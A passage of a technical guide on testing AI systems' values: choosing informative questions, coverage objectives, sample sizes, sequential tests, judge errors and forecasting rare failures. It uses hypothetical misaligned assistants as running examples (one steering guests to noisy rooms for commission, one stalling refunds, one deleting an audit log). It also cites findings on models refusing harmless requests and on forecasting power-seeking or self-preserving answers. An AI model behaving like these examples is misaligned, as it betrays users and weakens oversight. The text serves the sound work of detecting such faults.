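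Yan and colleagues search for questions in much the same way a values tester would. They prefer questions to which models suggest varied answers, then have a language model remove options until the choices diverge. Offered a list of board-game tokens, four models all picked the meeple, a small wooden figure. With the meeple removed, they chose a knight, a thimble, a cone and a car. Such questions would get excellent disagreement scores, but a model's choice of token is no reason to fail it. AdAEM is partly protected from this problem because it measures differences in the values that answers express, not in the answers themselves. That protection fails if its classifier labels a harmless habit as expressing a value.

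A tester can check for this by instructing two different models to follow each of two value functions in turn. The answers might look like this:

| System | Noisy-room request | Rainbow colour |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1, told to serve the guest | Quiet room | Red |
| Model 1, told to earn commission | Noisy room | Red |
| Model 2, told to serve the guest | Quiet room | Blue |
| Model 2, told to earn commission | Noisy room | Blue |

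The answers to the hotel request depend on the instructions, so the request measures something about values, whereas the answers to the colour question depend on the model and identify only which model is answering. Duan and colleagues did half of this check with o3-mini, giving one model different values but not giving different models the same value. Changing the stakes is another useful test. An assistant that cares about commission should book the noisy room less often as the commission falls, while one that habitually picks the first room on the list won't change its choice.

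Software around a model can also create differences. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 4 Opus refused a harmless request for a synthetic-biology study plan that Claude 4 Sonnet answered. They attribute such refusals to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. Some larger models also refused to write ordinary Rust code, apparently because the code used a feature called "unsafe". These refusals matter when judging the finished product, but a tester trying to identify the model's value function should record filtered responses separately and rewrite requests whose wording might trigger a refusal by accident.

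### Failures that every candidate shares

A search for disagreement misses questions on which every candidate gives the same bad answer. Zhang and colleagues found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They read this as a breach of the specification's instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion, although the refusal fits its rules on accuracy. Either way, a search for disagreement among these models would not have found this case. All five models failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement.

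Language models are likely to share failures because, as *Shared Imagination* notes, they often have similar architectures, training data and training methods. Using models from several companies reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and a judge model may have the same blind spot as the systems it judges. Golan and colleagues needed people's answers to discover that none of their nine models fully explained human judgments. Without those answers, the experiment would have shown only where the models differed.

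The tester can add the human standard to the committee as another candidate. If every system gives the same answer to a question but the standard requires a different one, that question then counts as a disagreement. This takes more work than comparing systems with each other, because a written standard or a person has to supply the answers. The tester can also add deliberately faulty systems, such as an assistant instructed to stall refund requests. If a real assistant shares that fault, its answers will match the faulty system's and differ from the standard's.

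Both methods depend on the tester thinking of the fault or asking about the right situation, so she should also check a random sample of the questions on which all the candidates agree. If the candidates are all wrong on 1% of those questions, checking 100 of them against the human standard has a 63% chance of finding at least one error.

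## Balancing informative questions against coverage

A suite made only of questions on which the candidates disagree can misrepresent deployment. An assistant that earns commission for its operator would book the wrong room in five of the hundred hotel requests, so it fails about 5% of guests. It fails every time on a suite made of those five requests, which gives the right verdict but a failure rate twenty times too high. All five requests also concern the same conflict, so they give no evidence about refunds or group bookings.

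Researchers who shrink capability benchmarks have studied this problem more closely than those who test values. The benchmark researchers usually want a small set of questions that predicts a model's score on the full set, so coverage is their main concern.

### Four ways to score a set of questions

Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, starts from a table of scores that earlier models obtained on many benchmarks. Let r_ij be the correlation between benchmarks i and j across those models, and let A be the selected set. He compares four objectives, which apply equally well to single questions:

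- Facility location is Σ_j max_{i∈A} r_ij, with negative correlations counted as zero. Each benchmark j gets credit for its closest match in the selected set. The name comes from the problem of placing a few warehouses so that every customer is near one.
- Explained variance is Σ_j R²(j | A), where R²(j | A) is the share of the variation in j's scores that a linear regression on all the selected benchmarks explains.
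- Entropy measures how uncertain the selected scores are jointly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it rises with the determinant of their correlation matrix, much as in D-optimal design.
- Mutual information is H(A) + H(rest) − H(all), where H is entropy. It measures how much the selected and unselected scores reveal about each other.

The first two are coverage objectives because they add up how well the selected benchmarks predict each benchmark in the pool. The other two are information objectives. They measure uncertainty about scores, whereas the expected information gain used earlier measures uncertainty about the true candidate. Mutual information is not a coverage objective because it rewards the factor by which uncertainty shrinks, so halving a tiny uncertainty counts as much as halving a large one, although only halving the large one improves the predictions much.

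Smola selects the benchmarks greedily. For facility location, this reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible value. The proof again relies on diminishing returns, and on the total never falling when a benchmark is added. Let OPT be the value of the best set of k benchmarks. Adding all k of them to the current set would close the remaining gap to OPT, so at least one of them must close at least 1/k of the gap on its own, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k steps the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of OPT, which is always less than 1/e. For five benchmarks, this bound is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

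In practice, greedy selection does much better than the guarantee. For sets of three on Smola's four main datasets, it averaged at least 98.8% of the best facility-location value. Explained variance has no such fixed guarantee, because a benchmark that explains little alone can explain more when combined with another. Mutual information can fall as the set grows, and entropy's guarantee depends on an arbitrary constant. Even for facility location, the 63% guarantee applies to a total calculated from estimated correlations, not to the accuracy of predictions for a new model.

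### Three near-duplicates, an average and an outlier

Smola illustrates the difference with seven benchmarks. Three are near-duplicate chemistry subjects. Two others, such as history and law, are only weakly related to chemistry. The sixth is a slightly noisy average of those two, and the seventh is an outlier that correlates with none of the others.

Suppose the chemistry subjects correlate at 0.95 with each other, while history and law correlate at 0.2 with chemistry and with each other. The average of history and law, with a little noise added, then correlates at about 0.76 with each of them and at 0.25 with chemistry. The last column of the table gives the facility-location total for the three picks, which would be 7 if they represented every benchmark perfectly.

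| Objective | First pick | Second pick | Third pick | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location or explained variance | Chemistry | Average | Outlier | 6.4 |
| Entropy | Chemistry | Outlier | History or law | 5.9 |
| Mutual information | Average | Chemistry | Another chemistry subject | 5.5 |

The coverage objectives select a chemistry subject first because it also represents the other two. They select the average second because it represents history and law. They select the outlier third because it is then the only benchmark without a reasonable match.

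Each benchmark is equally uncertain on its own, so entropy gives no basis for choosing the first one. Smola breaks the tie by explained variance, which favours the chemistry benchmark. The entropy criterion then adds the outlier because chemistry predicts it worst, even though the outlier predicts none of the other benchmarks.

Selecting by mutual information puts the average first because the other benchmarks together predict 97% of its variation, a higher share than for any other benchmark. The third selection is a second chemistry subject, which the unselected chemistry subject predicts well. With these numbers, the selected subject scores only slightly higher than the outlier. A suite with three versions of the payroll-file scenario could waste a question in the same way.

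### How well each objective predicts scores

Smola tested the objectives on eleven tables of public results, repeatedly hiding some models and predicting their scores on the unselected benchmarks. The results for five selected benchmarks on his four main tables are below. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions were no better than guessing each benchmark's average.

| Data | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
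|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a knowledge test with 57 subjects | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB, 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, 49 benchmarks with most scores missing | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across 32 combinations of table and suite size, facility location was significantly better than mutual information in 15 and never significantly worse. The comparison with entropy gave the same result. An earlier version of the paper recommended mutual information because it beat entropy on small sets, but Smola withdrew that recommendation after finding that rounding errors had determined entropy's first pick.

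On the nine pooled leaderboards, the first item chosen by mutual information was usually the overall score of Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. By the estimated correlations, the other benchmarks predicted 95% of the variation in that score. However, it predicted only 17% of the variation in the other benchmarks, compared with 53% for a single astronomy test.

The advantage over random selection is largest for very small sets. On MTEB, facility location led by 0.157 with one benchmark but by only 0.023 with five, a difference that wasn't significant. Subramani, Gomez and Diab (2025) found a similar pattern in *SimBA* when they selected whole datasets to reproduce model rankings. Their target was a 0.95 correlation between the models' win rates on the subset and on the full benchmark. On MMLU, one well-chosen dataset out of 58 reached it, but random selection needed only 2.3 on average. On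 the more varied BigBenchLite, their method needed 21 of the 74 datasets and random selection needed 25.

The correlations in BenchPress are unreliable. The five picks made using explained variance had a predicted score of 0.756 but an actual score of −0.085, and no method significantly beat random selection. A team with a few dozen systems and an incomplete table of results may well have the same problem.

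The number of questions in each subject also matters when choosing which subjects to include. When Smola limited the test to 1% of MMLU's questions, choosing subjects by their benefit per question scored 0.836. Ignoring subject size scored 0.373, below the 0.707 from random selection, because large subjects used up the allowed questions.

### Coverage from the text alone

A tester with no earlier results can measure how similar questions are from their text. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, instruction following and tool use. They used a language model to turn each prompt, together with its reference answer or scoring rule, into an embedding. They then used facility location to choose the prompts whose embeddings best represented the rest. For each prompt, they kept only the similarities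 to its closest matches, because otherwise a few typical prompts seem to represent nearly everything and later choices become almost arbitrary.

One study compared facility location with random selection and twelve other methods on 18 models, for suites of 70 to 200 prompts. With 80 prompts, facility location estimated scores in five categories with an average relative error of 14%, compared with 21% for random selection. Choosing the hardest prompts gave an error of 69%, and choosing the prompts that correlated best with overall performance gave 49%. Both methods tended to take most of their prompts from a single benchmark. Facility location almost always did best, though one other method estimated the overall score slightly better with 200 prompts.

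The overall score can hide large errors in individual categories. If a suite rates a system ten points too high on honesty and ten too low on privacy, the errors cancel out in the average. Yao and colleagues therefore also measured the error in each category.

Text similarity can miss the difference that matters to a values test. Two hotel requests may be identical except that one room pays $5 in commission and the other $200. Their embeddings will be very close, so a coverage method may treat them as interchangeable. Yao and colleagues studied capability benchmarks, where the topic and format of a question are probably better guides to what it tests.

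### The random baseline

In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) doubt that careful selection matters much. They compared 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results for at least 84 models. Every method could use a new model's answers to 50 questions and the complete results of earlier models.

When the new models resembled the earlier ones, the average score on 50 random questions differed from the score on the full test by 4.8 percentage points. Using a regression fitted to the earlier models' results to predict the full-test score from the same kind of random sample reduced the error to 2.9 points. Trying 10,000 random samples and keeping the best reduced it only to 2.7, so most of the gain came from the regression rather than the choice of questions.

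*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) shows that selection can still help when there are enough earlier models. The method scores each question by dividing how much it reveals about the total score by its average overlap with the questions already selected. It is combined with a regression that also uses pairs of answers. With 30 earlier models and 5% of the questions, the combination predicted scores more accurately than random selection with ordinary regression, but it did poorly with very few earlier models.

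But regression predicts poorly when the new models are much stronger than the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and the strongest 30% as the new ones. The error of the plain random average stayed about the same, at 4.6 points, while that of the regression rose from 2.9 to 13.6. The regression was fitted to the relationship between weaker models' answers and their total scores, which didn't hold for the stronger models.

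Only augmented inverse propensity weighting still beat the plain average, with an error of 4.0 points. This method predicts the new model's answer to every question from the earlier models' answers, then corrects those predictions using the questions the new model answered. The correction keeps bad predictions from biasing the estimate when the sample is large, but the method helps less if the new model is unlike the earlier ones.

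For stronger models, Zhang and colleagues found that a plain random sample of 100 questions had an average error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the best method using 50. For familiar models, the best method was more accurate, with an error of 2.7 points compared with 3.3 for the random sample. These averages don't support the paper's claim that a random sample twice as large beats every method even for familiar models.

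A random sample is usually adequate but occasionally very bad. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, trace the bad cases to the similarity of the models. If models find the same questions hard, a sample with too many hard questions underrates all of them at once. The size of this shared error is proportional to

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

where ρ is the average correlation between the models' results and M is the number of models. If ρ is 0.3, going from 20 models to 2,000 reduces it by only about 5%.

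With BestRand, the tester draws many random samples of questions from a large pool and runs a few cheap models on the whole pool. The tester then keeps the sample on which those models' scores are closest to their scores on the pool. Across 70 benchmarks, BestRand had a lower average error than plain random sampling at every sample size. It also halved the risk of large errors compared with competing methods. The extra cost is small because the tester can reuse the cheap models' answers to judge every sample.

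### What carries over to tests of values

The benchmark studies are good evidence that a suite chosen for difficulty gives a misleading average, but they don't show that information is the wrong objective for telling candidates apart. If every candidate answers without error and no two give the same answers, the joint entropy of the answers to a set of questions equals the information those answers give about which candidate is the true one, so entropy is the right objective. The outlier in Smola's example doesn't predict any other score, but in a values test such a question could be the only one that exposes a particular fault.

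Tests of values may also be less redundant than tests of skills. Two underlying dimensions explain 90% of the variation in scores across MMLU's 57 subjects, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors to explain 77% of the variation across only eight safety benchmarks. If a good result on one kind of question is weaker evidence about the others, a small suite can leave out fewer kinds.

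Zhang and colleagues' result for stronger models probably applies even more strongly to values. Testers worry most about systems that behave unlike their predecessors, and predictions based on those predecessors are least reliable for such systems. A test suite can also estimate a system's average score accurately and still miss a serious fault. If a system deletes an audit log in one situation out of a hundred, a suite that never tests that situation can still estimate the average to within one percentage point.

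The tester's choice of similarity measure determines what a coverage method represents. Suppose she adds ten refund requests to the hundred hotel bookings and has results from a guest-serving assistant and a commission-earning one, neither of which stalls refunds. If she measures similarity by how often the two assistants both pass or both fail, facility location first picks any request that both handle well, then one of the five revealing requests. By this measure, those two represent the whole pool perfectly, and the first may well be a booking that stands in for all the refunds. Comparing the requests' text would separate refunds from bookings but might miss the conflict over commission.

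Smola found the same limit when he hid a whole group of benchmarks during selection. On MTEB and the pooled leaderboards, the selected benchmarks predicted the hidden group no better than random ones did. When he set the method to represent the group, the predictions improved significantly on MTEB, even though the method still couldn't select from the group.

### Quotas and mixed objectives

The simplest compromise is to set a quota for each value or situation. With 20 questions, a tester might require four about each of five values, including at least one per value that involves a long task, and then pick the most informative questions within each quota. Huang's rule of sampling from every software repository is a quota by situation.

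Yao and colleagues built something like this into facility location by setting the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, so a coding prompt can't represent a mathematics prompt even if the two are worded alike. Without this restriction, the method still beat random selection, so quotas seem to be more a useful precaution than a necessity. Smola suggests starting with a few mandatory benchmarks and choosing the rest greedily, which preserves the diminishing returns that the guarantee relies on.

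Quotas treat all questions within a group alike. A mixed objective instead weighs information against coverage for each question:

J(A) = λ · I(A)/I_max + (1 − λ) · F(A)/F_max

Here I(A) is the expected information gain about the candidates, F(A) is the coverage, and dividing each by its maximum puts both on a scale from 0 to 1. The weight λ is 1 for a purely informative suite and 0 for a purely representative one. If both parts have diminishing returns, so does the weighted sum, and the greedy method's 63% guarantee still holds.

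The noisy-room request yields 0.53 of a possible 2 bits about the four assistants, or 0.27 on this scale. A refund request yields no information about them, because none of the four stalls refunds. If the noisy-room request represents 2% of real requests and the refund request represents 10%, then with λ at 0.5 the noisy-room request scores 0.14 and the refund request 0.05. The refund request scores higher only if λ is below about 0.23.

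The right λ depends on how much the tester trusts her list of candidates, so it can't be calculated. If she thinks the list is nearly complete, she can set λ high. She should choose it before seeing any system's results and publish it with the suite, since changing it afterwards could change the verdict. The disagreement-weighted k-center selection described earlier also combines the two aims, but it multiplies distance by disagreement, so a question on which all systems agree can never be chosen first.

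### A random portion beside the targeted one

A tester can also split the suite, for example into 20 questions that target known conflicts of values and 20 drawn at random from real requests. The random questions provide an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use. They might also reveal a fault that nobody listed, although 20 questions will usually miss a rare fault.

She should report the two halves separately. A commission-earning assistant might fail all 20 targeted questions but only one of the 20 random ones. The pooled failure rate would be 52.5%, which hides how much more often the assistant fails in conflicts than with typical guests.

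The random half represents only the pool it comes from. If the tester draws it from questions that she or a language model wrote, it estimates the failure rate on such questions, but real guests may ask for other things. BestRand could reduce the risk of an unlucky draw, but only if the same questions are hard for the cheap models and the system under test. That seems more likely when testing for skill than when testing for a new fault in values.

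### Reweighting a targeted sample

Active testing lets evaluators favour informative questions and still estimate the overall failure rate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Active Testing* (2021) for cases where labelling the correct answers is expensive. They point out that testing a model where it is least certain will probably overstate its errors, because those cases tend to be harder than average.

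The same bias can be less harmful when a developer selects examples for training, because training has an offsetting error that testing lacks. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that difficult examples raise the measured error while overfitting lowers it, so the two biases partly cancel.

A tester can correct for this by drawing questions at random with known, unequal probabilities, then giving less weight to those that were more likely to be drawn. Suppose each of the five revealing hotel requests is ten times as likely to be drawn as each of the other 95. Each draw then has a 50 in 145 chance, or about 34%, of producing a revealing request. A commission-earning assistant that fails on exactly those five requests has a true failure rate of 5%, but its unweighted failure rate in the test would be about 34%.

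To remove the bias, she multiplies each result by 1/(Nq), where N is the number of requests in the pool and q is the probability of drawing that request. For a revealing request, q is 10/145, so a failure counts as 0.145. A failure on any other request would count as 1.45. The expected result is 0.345 × 0.145, or 5%, which matches the true failure rate in the pool.

The corrected estimate is also more precise here. With ten draws, repeats allowed, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for ten equally likely draws. But this gain depends on the tester having guessed correctly where the failures are. For an assistant that instead fails on five of the other requests, the standard error rises to 8.4 points. The estimate is still unbiased, but it is less precise than one from a plain random sample.

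Tests rarely ask the same question twice on purpose, so the weights have to allow for a shrinking pool. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) derives a suitable set. For the m-th of M questions, the weight is

v_m = 1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1]

where q_m is the probability of drawing that question from those still left. With a single draw this reduces to 1/(Nq). If the tester asks the whole pool, every weight is 1, since no selection has taken place.

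The ideal probability of drawing each question is proportional to the expected size of the model's failure on it. Nobody knows that size in advance, so Berrada, Kossen and colleagues estimated it with a second, often smaller language model in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025). On tasks such as classifying sentiment and hate speech, their estimates of the tested model's error were typically 25% to 50% closer to the truth than estimates from equally likely draws. The method did badly in one case because the dataset contained many wrong labels, and a values test with a faulty standard has the same weakness.

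Berrada and colleagues also estimate the uncertainty from a single run by resampling the weighted results. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, so they are useful as a warning but somewhat overconfident for a pass-or-fail decision.

Neyman allocation, a standard method in survey statistics, applies the same idea to quotas by giving each group a number of questions proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its results. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts it to language models. Suppose 90% of requests are ordinary and the assistant fails 1% of them, while 10% involve a conflict and it fails half of those. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so of 20 questions, 13 should be ordinary and seven should involve a conflict. The tester then weights the two failure rates by the original shares,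 90% and 10%.

Reweighting works only if every question in the pool has some chance of being selected. The greedy methods for information and coverage give each question a selection probability of either one or zero, so no weights can turn their results into an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. The weights also don't account for how much harm a failure would do, so serious failures, such as deleting an audit log, still need a separate rule.

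## Deciding how many questions and repeats are enough

A tester who has chosen her questions still has to decide how many to ask and how many bad answers to allow. Both numbers depend on the failure rate she would accept, the failure rate she would reject, and how often she is willing to be wrong in each case. For example, she might accept a hotel assistant that fails 2% of guests but reject one that fails 10%, and allow a 5% chance of error either way.

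Factory inspectors face the same problem when they decide whether to accept a batch of parts. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on their methods, defines a plan by the sample size n and the largest number of defects, c, that still lets the batch through. If the tester draws her questions at random, a system with failure rate p passes with probability

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to c

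where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. For each value of c, she finds the smallest n at which a system that fails 10% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing. She then calculates how often the same plan would fail an acceptable system.

| Failures allowed | Questions needed | False fails at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 44% |
| 1 | 46 | 23% |
| 2 | 61 | 12% |
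| 3 | 76 | 7% |
| 4 | 89 | 3% |

The shortest plan that meets both limits has 89 questions and allows four failures. The 29-question plan keeps false fails below 5% only for systems that fail less than about 0.2% of the time, so it suits behaviour that a good system almost never shows, such as deleting an audit log.

The number of questions needed depends heavily on the gap between the failure rate the tester will accept and the rate she wants to reject. If she also wants to reject systems that fail only 5% of the time, she needs roughly 400 questions. Giving a separate verdict on each value makes it more likely that an aligned system will fail somewhere. If she tests five values, each with a 5% chance of a false fail, an aligned system fails at least one about 23% of the time.

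### What a clean record proves

If a system passes all n randomly drawn situations, the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. For 20 situations the limit is about 14%, because a system with that failure rate would pass 20 random situations in a row only 5% of the time. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 situations, and lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If the tester divides 20 questions equally among five values, passing all four privacy questions is still compatible with a failure rate of 53% on privacy.

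These limits apply only to the pool from which she drew the situations at random. If she picked the questions by hand, she can't calculate a wider failure rate from the results, even with 300 questions. Hand-picked conflicts are often harder than ordinary requests, so passing them all may well be a good sign. But an assistant could pass 300 questions about commission and still stall refunds.

A very short test relies on assumptions about how the system works. The exact verification theorem assumes a robot that consistently maximises a reward built from known features. A test based on a list of candidate value functions assumes that the true one is on the list and that the tester knows how often systems slip. Suppose the acceptable candidate answers each question well 90% of the time, every unacceptable one does so 10% of the time, and each candidate's answers are independent. Three questions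 with a pass mark of two then give false-pass and false-fail rates of 2.8% each. This test uses far fewer than 89 questions, but its error rates don't apply to a system whose values aren't on the list.

### Stopping as soon as the result is clear

A fixed test wastes questions on a system that is obviously good or bad. But the tester can't keep checking the score and stop when she likes it. Suppose she uses the 29-question plan and gives any system that fails up to two more attempts, each with 29 new questions. A system with a 10% failure rate has about a 5% chance of passing one attempt but a 13% chance of passing at least one of three. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) explains that acting on repeated checks like this makes ordinary confidence intervals invalid.

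Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that allows for a check after every answer. The tester keeps a running total of the evidence for the unacceptable rate over the acceptable one. With rates of 10% and 2% and errors of 5%, the rules are:

- Each pass adds ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085.
- Each failure adds ln(0.10/0.02) = 1.609.
- She accepts the system when the total reaches ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.944 or lower.
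- She rejects it when the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.944 or higher.

Thirty-five passes in a row bring the total to −2.98, so she accepts the system. Two failures within the first five trials bring it to at least 2.96, so she rejects the system. If the second failure comes on the sixth trial, the total is only 2.88 and she continues testing. Each failure takes about 19 passes to cancel, so a system with one early failure needs 54 passes before she accepts it.

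About half of the systems with a 2% failure rate pass after exactly 35 questions. On average, those systems need about 55 questions and systems with a 10% failure rate need about 38, compared with 89 for the fixed plan. Wald's limits are approximate, but here they are conservative, giving about 3% false fails and just under 5% false passes.

The test works less well for systems between the two rates. The commission-earning assistant fails 5% of random bookings, so its chance of passing is close to even, and its test may run long. The tester should decide in advance on a maximum length and on how to treat a test that reaches it. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also warns that the savings from sequential methods depend on difficulty.

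If the answers arrive in batches, the tester can use group sequential testing, which Arviv and colleagues recommend. She fixes the number of checks beforehand and applies a stricter threshold at each one, which keeps the overall error rate at the chosen level. She can stop once the score is clearly above or below the pass mark. In results from 206 models that process images and text, stopping when a score was known to within 2.5 points cut the amount of testing by 80%. The researchers used batches of 100 and assumed that average scores follow a normal distribution, so Wald's test suits a few dozen questions better.

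*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute that stops testing when a score estimate is precise enough. Adaptive tests on an ability scale do this too, but this tool doesn't need calibrated items. By default, it calculates a range that contains the true score with 97% probability, and stops when that range is narrower than a chosen width. With 200 items, ten repeats each and a width of five percentage points, it would have removed 57–97% of the planned trials in nine experiments. The resulting scores differed by 0.6 points on average from those based on all the planned trials.

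A test can produce a precise score without running long enough to catch a rare event. Pilditch's tool therefore requires a range five times as narrow when the score is below 1%. In a test of values, this stricter rule helps only if the tester scores misconduct as 1 and good behaviour as 0. If she does the opposite, a system that misbehaves once in 200 trials scores 99.5%, and the tool doesn't require the narrower range. She also has to shuffle the questions, because an early run of easy ones could end the test too soon.

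### Asking the same question again

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

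To estimate a failure rate across situations, a tester should ask new questions, if she can, rather than repeat old ones. Asking about 20 situations five times each produces 100 answers, but if the system always behaves the same way in a given situation, they provide no more evidence than 20. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 answers are worth about 33 independent ones, by the earlier formula for items that repeat each other. Repeats are useful for finding out how reliable a system is in one important situation, such as a deadline with an unlocked payroll file.

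*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate pass rate for each prompt. If the prior is Beta(α, β), a standard distribution for an unknown proportion, then r passes in n attempts give the posterior Beta(α + r, β + n − r). With a flat prior (α = β = 1), ten passes in ten attempts give only a 69% probability that the true pass rate is above 0.9. Reaching 95% takes 28 passes in 28 attempts.

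The method aims to count the prompts whose pass rate is above a threshold. If F is the current probability that a prompt's pass rate is below the threshold, that prompt contributes F(1 − F) to the variance of the count. A prompt with F = 0.5 contributes 0.25, and one with F = 0.01 contributes about 0.01. The greedy version repeats the prompt whose next answer should reduce the variance most.

Compared with repeating every prompt equally, the method needed 43–44% fewer generations on two agentic benchmarks, ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and GAIA (questions that require web searches). It needed less than half as many on MT-Bench, where the researchers compared two models' answers to 80 prompts. On JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, with a threshold of 0.95, it needed almost as many generations as equal repetition.

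The poor result comes from the 0.95 threshold. The model refused most of the requests more than 95% of the time, but confirming this takes many repeats. From a flat prior, a prompt needs 58 straight refusals before there is a 95% probability that its pass rate is above 0.95, so the method distributed its repeats much as equal repetition did. With a threshold of 0.8, 13 straight refusals are enough. At thresholds of 0.8 or below, the method saved 54–84% by moving on to the few uncertain prompts.

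The per-prompt estimates also revealed failures that an average would hide. On JailbreakBench, there was a 90% probability that at least one harmful request had a refusal rate below 2%. On GAIA, the model answered 17 of 27 questions correctly in a single run, but the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 0.9 was six. Kher and colleagues treat the benchmark's prompts as a fixed set, so even unlimited repeats wouldn't show how the system handles other situations.

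### When the judge makes mistakes

So far, these calculations assume that someone scores every answer correctly. Many testers use a language model as the judge, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of its errors. Written in terms of failures, it is

measured failure rate = θs + (1 − θ)f

where θ is the true failure rate, s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of good answers that it wrongly flags.

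Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2% has a measured rate of 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.7%, and most of the flagged answers are good. At a true rate of 10%, the measured rate is 11.7%. The table shows how the 89-question plan performs with this judge and with one that never flags a good answer but misses 40% of failures.

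| Judge | False fails at a 2% failure rate | False passes at a 10% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 3% | 5% |
| Catches 90% of failures, flags 3% of good answers | 41% | 2% |
| Catches 60% of failures, flags no good answers | Under 1% | 38% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction, which in the same notation is

θ = (measured failure rate − f) / (s − f)

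For the first assistant, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03)/0.87, or 2%, which is the correct rate. The tester has to estimate s and f from answers that people have already labelled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in her confidence interval. This is rarely worth doing for a small suite, because measuring a 3% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 labelled good answers, whereas the test itself has only 89. It is easier for people to read every answer. If the answers are too long for that, people can check only the flagged ones, which removes the false alarms but doesn't find the missed failures.

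Judge errors matter even more when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000, about 63% of prompts would have at least one flagged answer after 10,000 samples, even if the model never failed. False alarms probably aren't the main explanation for Angell and colleagues' result of 74%. The same judge flagged at least one answer for only 18% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its false-alarm rate was probably much lower than one in 10,000.

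### Failures too rare to count

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that models that are right 99.9% and 99.999% of the time can both look perfect on a benchmark. Expected failures equal the number of queries times the failure rate (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a million queries would produce about 1,000 failures from the first model and ten from the second. Showing that a model meets the higher standard would take about 300,000 answers without a failure. Several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from far fewer answers.

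Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near-failures to predict how likely rarer queries are to produce an unwanted behaviour. They estimate the probability p that each evaluation query produces the behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). For the ten highest scores, they fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher, then extend the line to rarer queries. For example, if one query in 100 has a p of at least 1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 5%, the line predicts that one in 10,000 has a p of at least about 14% and one in 100,000 has a p of at least about 28%.

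Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the highest probability, across the deployment prompts, that a model would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. These forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on questions where no evaluation prompt had raised that probability above one half.

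*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) notes that these forecasts assume that the line stays straight well beyond the observed scores and that the evaluation set contains the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. On real user prompts marked as toxic, where failure meant starting a response with an offensive word, the forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial tasks, but it requires permission to change the system under test.

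Another approach makes the failure more common, then corrects the estimated rate to account for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 50 of 500 answers are harmful and their average weight is 0.001, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001/500, or one in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. But it requires access to the model's parameters, and it can miss failures that the altered model rarely produces.

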